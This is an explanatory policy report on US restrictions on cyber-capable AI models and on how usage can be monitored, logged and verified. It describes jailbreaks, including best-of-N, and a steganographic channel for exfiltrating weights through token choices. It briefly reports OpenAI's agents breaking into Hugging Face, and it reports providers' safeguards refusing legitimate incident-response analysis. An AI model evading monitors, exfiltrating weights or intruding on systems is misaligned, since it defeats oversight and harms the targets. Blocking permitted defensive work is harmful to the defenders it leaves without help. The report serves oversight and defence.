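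It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to their home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But a Fable user receives only text, not the weights or source code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

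Commerce could reply that access is enough to copy a model's abilities through distillation, or training another model on a very large number of its answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would work, because the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs even though a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from them.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He thought that export controls clearly apply to the weights and arguably to dangerous outputs, but he was far from sure that they cover all remote use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech filed a federal lawsuit challenging the restriction.

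### The disputed jailbreak

The facts behind the restriction were as hard to check as the law. Giving the government's side, former White House AI czar David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards) that made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

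Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

Both sides may have been describing the same behaviour, since finding flaws helps both defenders and attackers. Whether that behaviour justified a ban depends on how much more Fable revealed than other models did. Anyone with the codebase and the prompts could have measured the difference by giving several models the same task. Anthropic's statement of 12 June included neither, and the company said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

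On 14 June, 54 security professionals published an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the restriction. Signatories included Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos. They accepted that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws and writing exploits. But they argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could identify insecure code equally well, and that the restriction took the best tools away from defenders.

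Some signatories work for security vendors, which have a commercial interest in keeping access. But the letter also asked the government to commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks, and the case for such a process did not depend on who was right about Fable.

### The partial easing

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners", listed in an annex, could use Mythos 5 without a licence (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The easing also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. More than 100 companies and institutions were to get access, according to an unnamed source in the South China Morning Post (2026, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*). The public got Fable back on 30 June, after 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between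 Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

Within a month of an order that ruled out licensing, a government department had drawn up a list of organisations that could use a commercial model. The annex naming them gives the government good evidence of who was supposed to have access, without relying on the developer's word. A water company or rival security firm left off the list had no public criteria it could use to argue for inclusion.

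### Is this licensing in practice?

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 at the same time. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of partners, and that it had told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

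Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare on 13 October, calls the outcome a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner, a vice president at a left-leaning think tank, had made the same argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the government decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening, so it had good reason not to treat the government's request as optional.

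Conner concedes that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he worries that secrecy makes abuse hard to detect. For example, the government could give one party's national committee early access before an election and refuse the other party's, and the public might never find out.

The administration describes the framework as voluntary and as balancing US leadership in AI against risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It can cite the clause in its order that rules out licensing, and argue that the June restriction was an emergency measure under a separate law and that it lifted most of the restriction within weeks. In September it moved towards what Trump called "self-policing", when six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and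 outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI held back a general release until the government agreed to it. It is less certain that the term still applies, since the evidence covers only two companies over less than a month, before the administration had finished the framework. A licensing system would also normally have published rules that apply to every company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the harsher judgement that the government had created the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and imposed only after release. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. It may have had good technical reasons to single out Anthropic's, but a rival or a customer couldn't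 know without seeing comparable test results.

The framework might settle some of this, but the White House has kept it secret. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in October, when Conner listed which models it covers as an open question.

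There was no sign of publication by early December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), when officials met the companies on 3 December, they discussed the September accord and set dates for its controls, such as hiring external auditors by the end of the year. Outsiders can therefore expect auditors by then, but they learned nothing about the NSA's threshold from the meeting.

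### The testing agreements of CAISI and AISI

The United States already had a civilian route for testing models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provide for access to major new models before and after public release. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Helpers Blog's *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026), a minor source. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

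AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, also relies on voluntary access. It was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos, and it helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. AISI publishes many of its results, such as those from its cyber ranges, while the public has no comparable results from the NSA's benchmark.

Testing before release has limits, because even a long test can only sample the ways people might phrase a request. The Fable dispute is an example. Anthropic says the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. But within days of the launch, a researcher at Amazon had found something that alarmed the White House.

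A testing agreement also doesn't settle who acts on the results. In June, the Commerce Department imposed its restriction after a tip from a company, although the government had already helped test the model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends giving CAISI the lead role in evaluation, because the order relies on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies and leaves NIST in a supporting role. A civilian body could probably publish more of its methods than the NSA can, but it would still need the NSA's knowledge of what foreign attackers can already do, since a model's danger depends partly on how much it adds to their abilities.

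### ENISA's wait for Mythos

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to negotiate with Anthropic for access. Anthropic made its offer after a meeting with the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Some press reports in June treated ENISA as already having access, but an ENISA official said at the time that it did not. With no public list of members, reporters could easily get this wrong.

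Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that the talks then turned to "secure access" on the European side. They also covered how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Governments have good reason to care about this, because a developer that monitors its users could learn which public systems an agency is testing and where they are weak.

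The June restriction complicated the negotiations, and foreign institutions' access remained unresolved after it was eased that month. On 10 September, more than three months after the offer, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. One unnamed person said AISI did not get it either. ENISA could therefore check claims about Mythos 5, but not whether they still held for Anthropic's latest model.

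The reason is not public, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company may have made the decision itself, or the US government may have asked for it. Conner asks whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A blanket ban seems unlikely, because ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September (Newman 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), and AISI has since published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. But an ally that wants Mythos 5.1 can't tell from the public record whether to lobby Anthropic or Washington. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a broader shift of access decisions from open politics to national security.

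### How outsiders could check a secret process

The government could make its decisions easier to check, without publishing the benchmark, by naming each covered frontier model and the date it was designated. Outsiders could then compare the designations with public evidence such as AISI's range results. If two models performed about equally well on those ranges and the NSA had designated only one, journalists and rival developers could ask why. The comparison would be rough because the NSA may test different skills, but outsiders currently can't make it at all.

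A congressional committee could examine the parts that have to stay secret by reading the framework and the partner lists in closed session, and could ask whether officials had applied the same criteria to every applicant. Several senators have written to the administration for information about the framework, and they may soon have more leverage. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have promised extensive oversight of AI.

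Neither step would help allied governments much, because they have no seat on a congressional committee. They would need to see the test results, or have access to the same version of the model to run their own tests.

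## How can anyone tell what an approved user does with the model?

A government that helps choose a model's first users doesn't automatically learn what they do with it. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the best evidence is the log of each session. Developers normally delete the text of these logs after about a month, and under some customers' contracts they keep no text.

### What a session leaves behind

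Suppose a tester at an approved security firm asks a hosted model to examine a client's VPN gateway, the machine that lets the client's staff log in from home. The request arrives with an account identifier and a timestamp. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for the firm's software to run a command, such as a scan of the gateway. The software runs the scan on the firm's own computer and sends the result back in the next prompt. The model then writes an exploit. Meanwhile, automated systems called misuse classifiers score the exchange and flag or block requests that look harmful.

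| Record | What the developer keeps | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Account, time and amount of use | Usually kept, even when it keeps no text | Its own login and billing records |
| Prompts and outputs | Usually 30 days | Only what its software saves |
| Tool calls and their results | The same as prompts, because they pass through the conversation | What its software saves, plus traces on the machines that ran the commands |
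| Classifier flags | Usually kept | Alerts, under some newer arrangements |
| What the user does with an output elsewhere | Nothing | Only what its computers happen to record |

OpenAI tells API customers that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect someone from harm.

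If the tester copies the exploit to a laptop and runs it by hand, the developer has no record of the attack. The evidence is on the laptop and in the gateway's logs. Even a complete developer log therefore covers only what the user asked for and what the model produced. To find out whether anyone used the exploit, an investigator would have to match the log against records from the target, for example by comparing times and network addresses.

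The customer's own log can fill some gaps if nobody has tampered with it. An opinion piece in TechRadar advises companies to store prompts, outputs and tool use where the model can't reach them, so the record survives if the model misbehaves.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing the request. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but they can't compare it with earlier ones.

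Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic therefore required 30 days of data retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, from 9 June 2026. This overrode earlier zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

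Anthropic had already excluded customers with zero data retention (ZDR) from its Cyber Verification Program. In April, the application form, *Cyber Use Case*, described them as "not currently eligible". By July, they could join if they set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. The terms in force in December still require retention, except that an organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can now use the programme with ZDR for its internal work.

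OpenAI is less strict. Approval for Daybreak does not include ZDR, but a customer can have both. A ZDR project that uses the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model must also have a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. After giving written notice, OpenAI can withdraw a customer's ZDR for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag.

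Private Safety Processing is an attempt to look for patterns without letting OpenAI's staff read the text. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), a ZDR customer's text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, where automated systems compare related interactions. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share more.

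Anthropic is introducing a similar system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that flags go directly to the customer and Anthropic's staff don't need to review them. The system was not yet generally available under the December terms.

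Both systems should work well against a stolen password or a dishonest employee, because the customer wants to know about either. They are much weaker when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI would at least receive a warning it could act on, but Anthropic's announcement describes no equivalent signal to its own staff. An outside investigator would have to ask the suspect for the text, and the suspect could delete it first, although tamper-evident logs would make the deletion detectable.

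### From a flag to a decision

Before it introduced tiers, Anthropic sorted risky cyber requests into two groups. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* states that "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, remained blocked for everyone, while approved users could make "high risk dual use" requests, such as writing an exploit. Monitoring approved users therefore matters most for the dual-use group.

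Classifiers are fast enough to check every exchange, but a single exchange may contain little evidence of what the user is doing. Account-level analysis looks for patterns, such as repeated flags or a sudden change in when and how someone uses an account. Human reviewers can then examine the few cases where context matters. Anthropic staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A flag can allow a small group of approved reviewers to read them, and the company records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot change. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes a similar mix of classifiers, reasoning models, user reports and human review.

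This process does catch people. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In a fuller report on these accounts, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) question whether an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques is a good guide to how dangerous they are. If they are right, reviewers can't just read the most advanced-looking sessions. The number of bans doesn't show how many attackers Anthropic missed or how many honest users it banned by mistake.

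To judge a classifier, an outsider needs both the share of malicious sessions it catches and the share of honest sessions it wrongly flags. Published figures for 2026 models do not always give both. Anthropic's test of its Defense Access safeguards measured only the first, because every task was an attack. Anthropic has also said that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions, but that figure combines correct and mistaken interventions and covers biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity.

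### Why most alerts can be false

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose users run 1,000,000 sessions in a month, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are malicious. A classifier detects 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It produces 950 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 9% of the alerts are real. False alerts outnumber true ones because there are 999 honest sessions for every malicious one. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each alert, a month's alerts would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work.

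Now suppose vetting users removes nine in ten of the malicious sessions. The last column also includes a higher rate of false alarms, because approved users do security work all day and a classifier designed for the general public would probably flag more of their honest sessions.

| Per million sessions | No vetting | Vetted users | Vetted users, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
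| True alerts | 950 | 95 | 95 |
| Malicious sessions missed | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| False alerts | 9,990 | 9,999 | 99,990 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8.7% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

Vetting makes the programme safer, since the classifier misses 5 malicious sessions instead of 50. But it also makes each alert less likely to indicate real misuse, so if a developer suspended every flagged user, almost all of those suspended would be honest.

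However, vetting gives the reviewer a known person to question. Suppose the developer in the middle column asks for proof of authorisation after every alert. If users supply proof in 95% of the honest cases and a convincing forgery in 10% of the malicious ones, about 500 honest and 86 malicious cases remain. This list is much more manageable, and roughly one in seven of its cases is malicious.

### When a test and an attack look alike

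A penetration tester and an attacker could type exactly the same prompts about a gateway and get the same answers. A better classifier can't tell them apart from the text alone, because the difference is whether the gateway's owner agreed to the test.

The evidence of that agreement is usually a signed scope of work, which names the client, the systems the firm may test, the dates and any techniques that are off limits. A reviewer could compare this document with the addresses in the session's tool calls and check, for example, that a scanned gateway belongs to the client and that the scan took place during the agreed week. A past contract, like one a small firm may submit when it applies to Anthropic, can't show that the firm has permission to test its current target.

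An attacker could forge the document, so the reviewer should also contact the client using details from an independent source. The client might not own the target. Public registries of domains and network addresses can help the reviewer check ownership, although a cloud provider may reassign an address to a different customer. Some sessions have no identifiable target, such as when a researcher tests a copy of a program on their own computer.

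OpenAI relies heavily on contractual promises. Under its *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, a business customer guarantees that its application is accurate and takes responsibility for all activity under its approved credentials. The customer must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects misuse, and must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if it breaks the terms. OpenAI can suspend the customer's access without a refund. These terms give an honest firm good reasons to supervise its staff, but a firm that joined to attack people is unlikely to report itself. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's checks on applicants are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

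### Why Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model

In July 2026, safeguards of this kind hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its security team wanted AI models to help reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

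The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. It completed an analysis in hours that Hugging Face said would usually take days. Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and vetting a capable model that they can run themselves. It did not argue against safeguards on hosted models.

SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports the view of Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, that no frontier provider offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. That slightly overstates the gap, because Anthropic was already accepting applications for dual-use work, though its description of the programme at the time mentioned exploits and offensive tools, not incident response. Defense Access now covers incident response,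 but a team that applies after discovering a break-in could easily get its answer too late, even if Anthropic meets its two-day target. The intruder at Hugging Face moved through the company's systems over a weekend.

The refusals also reduced what anyone else could verify. Once the team moved to its own hardware, no AI developer had a record of the analysis. This did no harm here, but if many defenders did the same, there would be less ordinary security work on hosted models to compare an unusual session with, and that session would be harder to interpret.

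### Who should read the logs?

Hugging Face noted that running the model on its own systems also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it referred to, inside the company. Critics of mandatory identity checks point out that stolen records of security work would give a thief a list of targets. Full logs might also contain working exploits for those targets.

Deleting the text after 30 days limits this danger, but it also destroys evidence. If a hospital discovers a break-in two months later, the developer may no longer have the relevant prompts unless a classifier flagged them at the time. As a compromise, the developer could keep account identifiers, times and flags for longer than the text. Investigators could then find out which accounts were active, but not what their users asked for.

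The developer is in the best position to search for misuse because it can compare customers. If someone spreads an attack across five accounts, each customer sees only its own part. But the developer doesn't know which tests a client has authorised, and it loses revenue if it removes a customer.

The customer knows what its staff are supposed to be doing. Many of Anthropic's customers in regulated industries also want their own people to review flagged activity, because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. But a customer can't be the only reviewer of its own conduct.

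A regulator with legal powers could demand the developer's logs and compare them with the customer's scope of work, which it could also demand. It would be better placed than anyone else to resolve a disputed case. But foreign companies would have good reason to worry about another government reading about their weaknesses. It therefore makes more sense for a regulator to request particular records after an incident than to receive a constant feed.

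An independent body could read a sample of cases on the developer's premises without taking copies. It would have less reason than the developer to excuse a valuable customer, but it would need the developer's cooperation unless it had legal powers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programme terms describe review by the developer or the customer and give no routine role to a regulator or independent body.

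These roles can be combined. The developer could search across accounts, the customer could supply evidence of authorisation, and an independent body could check a sample of alerts to see whether the developer resolved them sensibly.

Finding the misuse that classifiers miss is much harder. In the invented example without vetting, 50 of the about 989,000 sessions that the classifier did not flag are malicious. A reviewer choosing sessions at random would have to read nearly 20,000, on average, to find one of them.

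Testing the monitoring directly would be more efficient. The independent body could use approved accounts to run realistic attacks against systems it owns, and count how many the developer notices. The developer would have to agree to the exercise in advance, but its reviewers shouldn't know which accounts were involved or when the tests would happen.

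## Can cryptography and hardware replace trust in the company's records?

An auditor who samples a developer's alerts still has to trust that the developer has not edited its logs. Cryptography can reduce the need for this trust by showing that a record has not changed since a certain date. Secure chips and mathematical proofs can show which software ran, or that a particular model produced a particular answer. These tools differ greatly in maturity. Hashes take little compute and engineers have used them for decades, but researchers have tested proofs of a model's output only on open-weight models, most of them small.

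### Hashes, and proving possession of a secret flaw

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. With a good function such as SHA-3, nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to make two files with the same hash. Someone who publishes a file's hash is therefore committed to that file without revealing it.

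In April 2026, Anthropic did this for flaws that Mythos Preview had found but that the company could not yet describe publicly. It published 15 SHA-3 hashes, each of a report or a working exploit, for targets including web browsers, cryptography libraries and the Linux kernel. Anthropic promised to publish each document when it makes the flaw public. Anyone can then hash the document and compare the result with the hash from April. A match will show that Anthropic had that exact document in April.

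Until then, the hashes show very little. Anthropic notes that the files "could be empty". A dishonest company could also hash thousands of guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Outsiders can guard against this by counting the hashes whose files the company never reveals, but they need a full list of hashes. Anthropic has kept a public ledger since 22 May, with one hash per finding. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the ledger also records which findings the company has revealed.

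The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its hashes. Anthropic says that "Date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. An outsider can rely only on the date someone else first saw the hash. Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic did not update the ledger for about three months and then added the backlog. For a finding that first appeared in that batch, the hash proves possession only from late summer, whatever date the ledger gives. VulnCheck, the security firm that published Garrity's analysis, had called the ledger "a meaningful first step" that needed follow-through.

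Cyber-capable models might eventually find weaknesses in the mathematics behind such commitments. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of the AES cipher. Neither is a hash function, and Anthropic says the attacks do not currently affect any production system.

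### Logs that show tampering

A developer can use hashes to protect a log by hashing each entry together with the previous entry's hash. If someone later edits entry 5,000, its hash and every hash after it change. The developer could recompute those hashes to hide the edit, so an outsider must already hold one of the originals. If the developer sends its newest hash to a regulator every evening, the regulator can detect later changes to any entry logged up to that point. The developer should also post the hash publicly, because otherwise it could keep one log for the regulator and another for an auditor.

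An outsider may have to process thousands of entries in a long chain to check one of them. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes each entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which is the root. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million, the developer supplies the entry and about 20 hashes. The outsider hashes them together and checks that the result equals the root.

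Log entries are often short and predictable. Anyone with the hash of an entry such as "Firm A, 3 November" could discover its content by hashing likely guesses. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and keeping the number secret until it reveals the entry.

Commitments could also ease the conflict between deleting prompts and preserving evidence. A developer could delete a session's text after 30 days, keep the hash, and give the customer the random number. If a dispute arose months later, a customer who had kept the text could prove it was the original. However, this would not stop a dishonest customer from deleting its copy.

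However, a developer can commit to a false entry as easily as to a true one, because the hash only reveals whether the entry was changed later.

### A month of requests from 200 organisations

In this invented case, a regulator wants to confirm that last month's requests to a cyber-capable model came only from 200 approved organisations. The check could run as follows:

1. Before the month begins, the developer commits to the register of organisations and their account numbers.
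2. Each evening, it sends the regulator the root of a Merkle tree of that day's requests, along with the number of entries.
3. After the month ends, the regulator picks 300 entries at random, in a way that the developer could not have predicted.
4. The developer opens those entries and the register, and the regulator looks up each account.

If 1% of the logged requests came from accounts off the register, the chance that none of the 300 requests the regulator picks at random is from such an account is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The regulator therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That chance depends heavily on the share of such requests in the log and hardly at all on the log's length.

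| Share of requests off the register | Chance of finding one in 300 samples | Chance of finding one in 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

A single break-in might take a few hundred requests out of many millions, and a sample of this size would almost certainly miss it. But account lookups are easy to automate, so the regulator could check the account number on every entry against the register without reading any prompts. It could save the random samples for slower checks, such as phoning the firm named in an entry to ask whether it made the request. A call might uncover a stolen credential, which would pass the register check.

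### Requests missing from the log

The regulator draws its sample from the log, so it learns nothing about requests that the developer never logged. The developer could serve an unapproved 201st organisation from a separate set of machines, and all 300 checks would still pass. Approved customers could check that their own requests appear in the log, but the 201st would have no reason to report that its requests were missing.

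To find out whether the log is complete, the regulator needs a separate account of which chips the developer has, how long they ran and what they were doing. It can then compare the work the chips could have done with the work that the log, training and research explain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes the allocation of computing power in the non-public information that auditors should see. The paper describes four levels of audit, and at the highest an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. It does not consider the top two levels feasible yet.

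Hardware accounting would catch only large omissions. Suppose 50,000 chips ran for 30 days, which is 36 million chip-hours, and the regulator could explain 99% of them. That would leave 360,000 chip-hours unexplained. On AISI's hardened cyber range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, which would buy 56 chip-hours at an assumed $3 each. The unexplained chip-hours could therefore hide more than 6,000 such runs.

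Monitoring the network could catch smaller omissions. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) assume that a secure log records every message between the model's servers and the outside world, and that no answer can leave the data centre unless it matches a logged request. Somebody else would have to make both assumptions true. A regulator would need to inspect the building's connections for other routes out, and even then the developer might be running a second copy of the model in another building. States that wanted to check each other's data centres would face the same problem.

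### Secure hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or alter what runs there. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a secret key that never leaves the chip. In this process, called remote attestation, an outsider can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compare the hash with that of software they have inspected.

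*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a secure enclave to test a model when the developer won't hand over its weights and the auditor won't hand over its test questions. Both parties check the enclave's attestation, then encrypt their files so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a signature that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Later, a user can get a similar signature with each answer, showing that it came from the model the auditor tested. Customers of a cyber-capable model could use this to confirm that they have the tested version.

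The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model whose 8 billion parameters (weights) had been compressed to 4 bits each. It processed only 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's text puts the ratio at 21.7, but that figure matches the cost of running the model on ordinary processors without an enclave. Using ordinary processors instead of a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave then roughly doubled that.

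Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production system using GPUs with secure modes could cost as little as five times the normal amount. When they wrote, though, those modes did not work across several GPUs at once, which the largest models require. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concluded that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably have to become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

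Attestation also moves trust from the developer to the chip maker, since anyone with the maker's signing keys could forge a signature. In the prototype, Amazon supplied both the secure hardware and the cloud service. Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models, so a regulator auditing Anthropic might not consider Amazon independent. An auditor could repeat the test on several makers' hardware and let outsiders choose whose signature to believe. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that one broken enclave would then be enough to leak the weights or the questions. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that the approach does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

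Researchers keep finding weaknesses in secure hardware. Some designs leak information through side effects such as timing, and others fail when someone tampers with the memory. Attacks that require physical access are a bigger problem here than in most uses of the technology, because the company being examined, or its cloud provider, keeps the machines in its own building. Verifiers can refuse signatures from versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has reported.

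Even a sound attestation only identifies the software. Someone still has to read the code and confirm, for example, that it logs every request and never skips the misuse classifiers. If the developer updates its servers every week, the reviewer has to repeat the work every week.

### Re-running a sample of answers

An auditor with access to the model can check a logged answer by running the model again with the same seed, the number that starts its random number generator. Language models choose each token partly at random, so a second run normally produces different text, but a run with the same seed should make almost exactly the same choices.

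For example, a model might score the word "open" at 2.0 and "close" at 1.9. The seed adds 0.3 to the first and 0.6 to the second, for totals of 2.3 and 2.5, so the model writes "close". An auditor with the same model, prompt and seed will get the same totals, apart from tiny rounding differences. These depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and they change the choice only when the two highest totals are almost tied.

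*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. For each logged token, the verifier measures how far its total falls below that of the token the verifier would have chosen, then averages the gaps over many tokens. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched the verifier's choice exactly. After 300 tokens, the test could distinguish almost perfectly between a model and a copy compressed to 4 bits. The developer does no extra work, and the verifier can process a finished answer several times faster than the model wrote it.

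The largest model in these tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters. When the provider and the verifier used different chips, the basic test did not reliably detect a small change in the randomness of this model's word selection. A regulator could still use the method to check that customers got the version of a cyber-capable model that the developer had declared, but not to check whether separate misuse classifiers were running.

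The verifier needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Song points out that a customer of a closed model never has these, so in practice an auditor would have to work on the developer's premises. The developer could also defeat the check by running the declared model on a harmless prompt, logging that exchange, and sending the customer something else. The logged answer would pass, and an auditor could detect the swap only by comparing the log with the customer's own copy.

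### Detecting stolen weights

A trusted access programme can't restrict someone who has stolen the model's weights. An intruder who controls the developer's server could steal them by hiding their data in normal-looking answers, writing "open" for a 0 and "close" for a 1 wherever the model rates the two words almost equally likely. An accomplice posing as a customer would collect the answers and decode them. Re-running the answers can help detect this kind of theft.

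In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, an isolated server re-runs a random sample of logged answers and flags tokens that are unlikely given the seed. They tested it on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder could hide stolen data in less than 0.5% of the outgoing information without triggering the detector. Stealing a one-terabyte model, which might otherwise take about a day, would take more than 200 days, and the model might be out of date by then. The design does not cover weights stolen another way, such as from a backup.

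Deciding when to raise an alarm is difficult because honest servers also produce mismatches. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first token the 2025 method classes as dangerous. Within 250 responses, the rule raised a false alarm on nearly every honest stream, and it never caught an intruder who did not know the seeds. The test is slightly harsh on the 2025 method, since the 2025 paper did not specify how to combine evidence over time.

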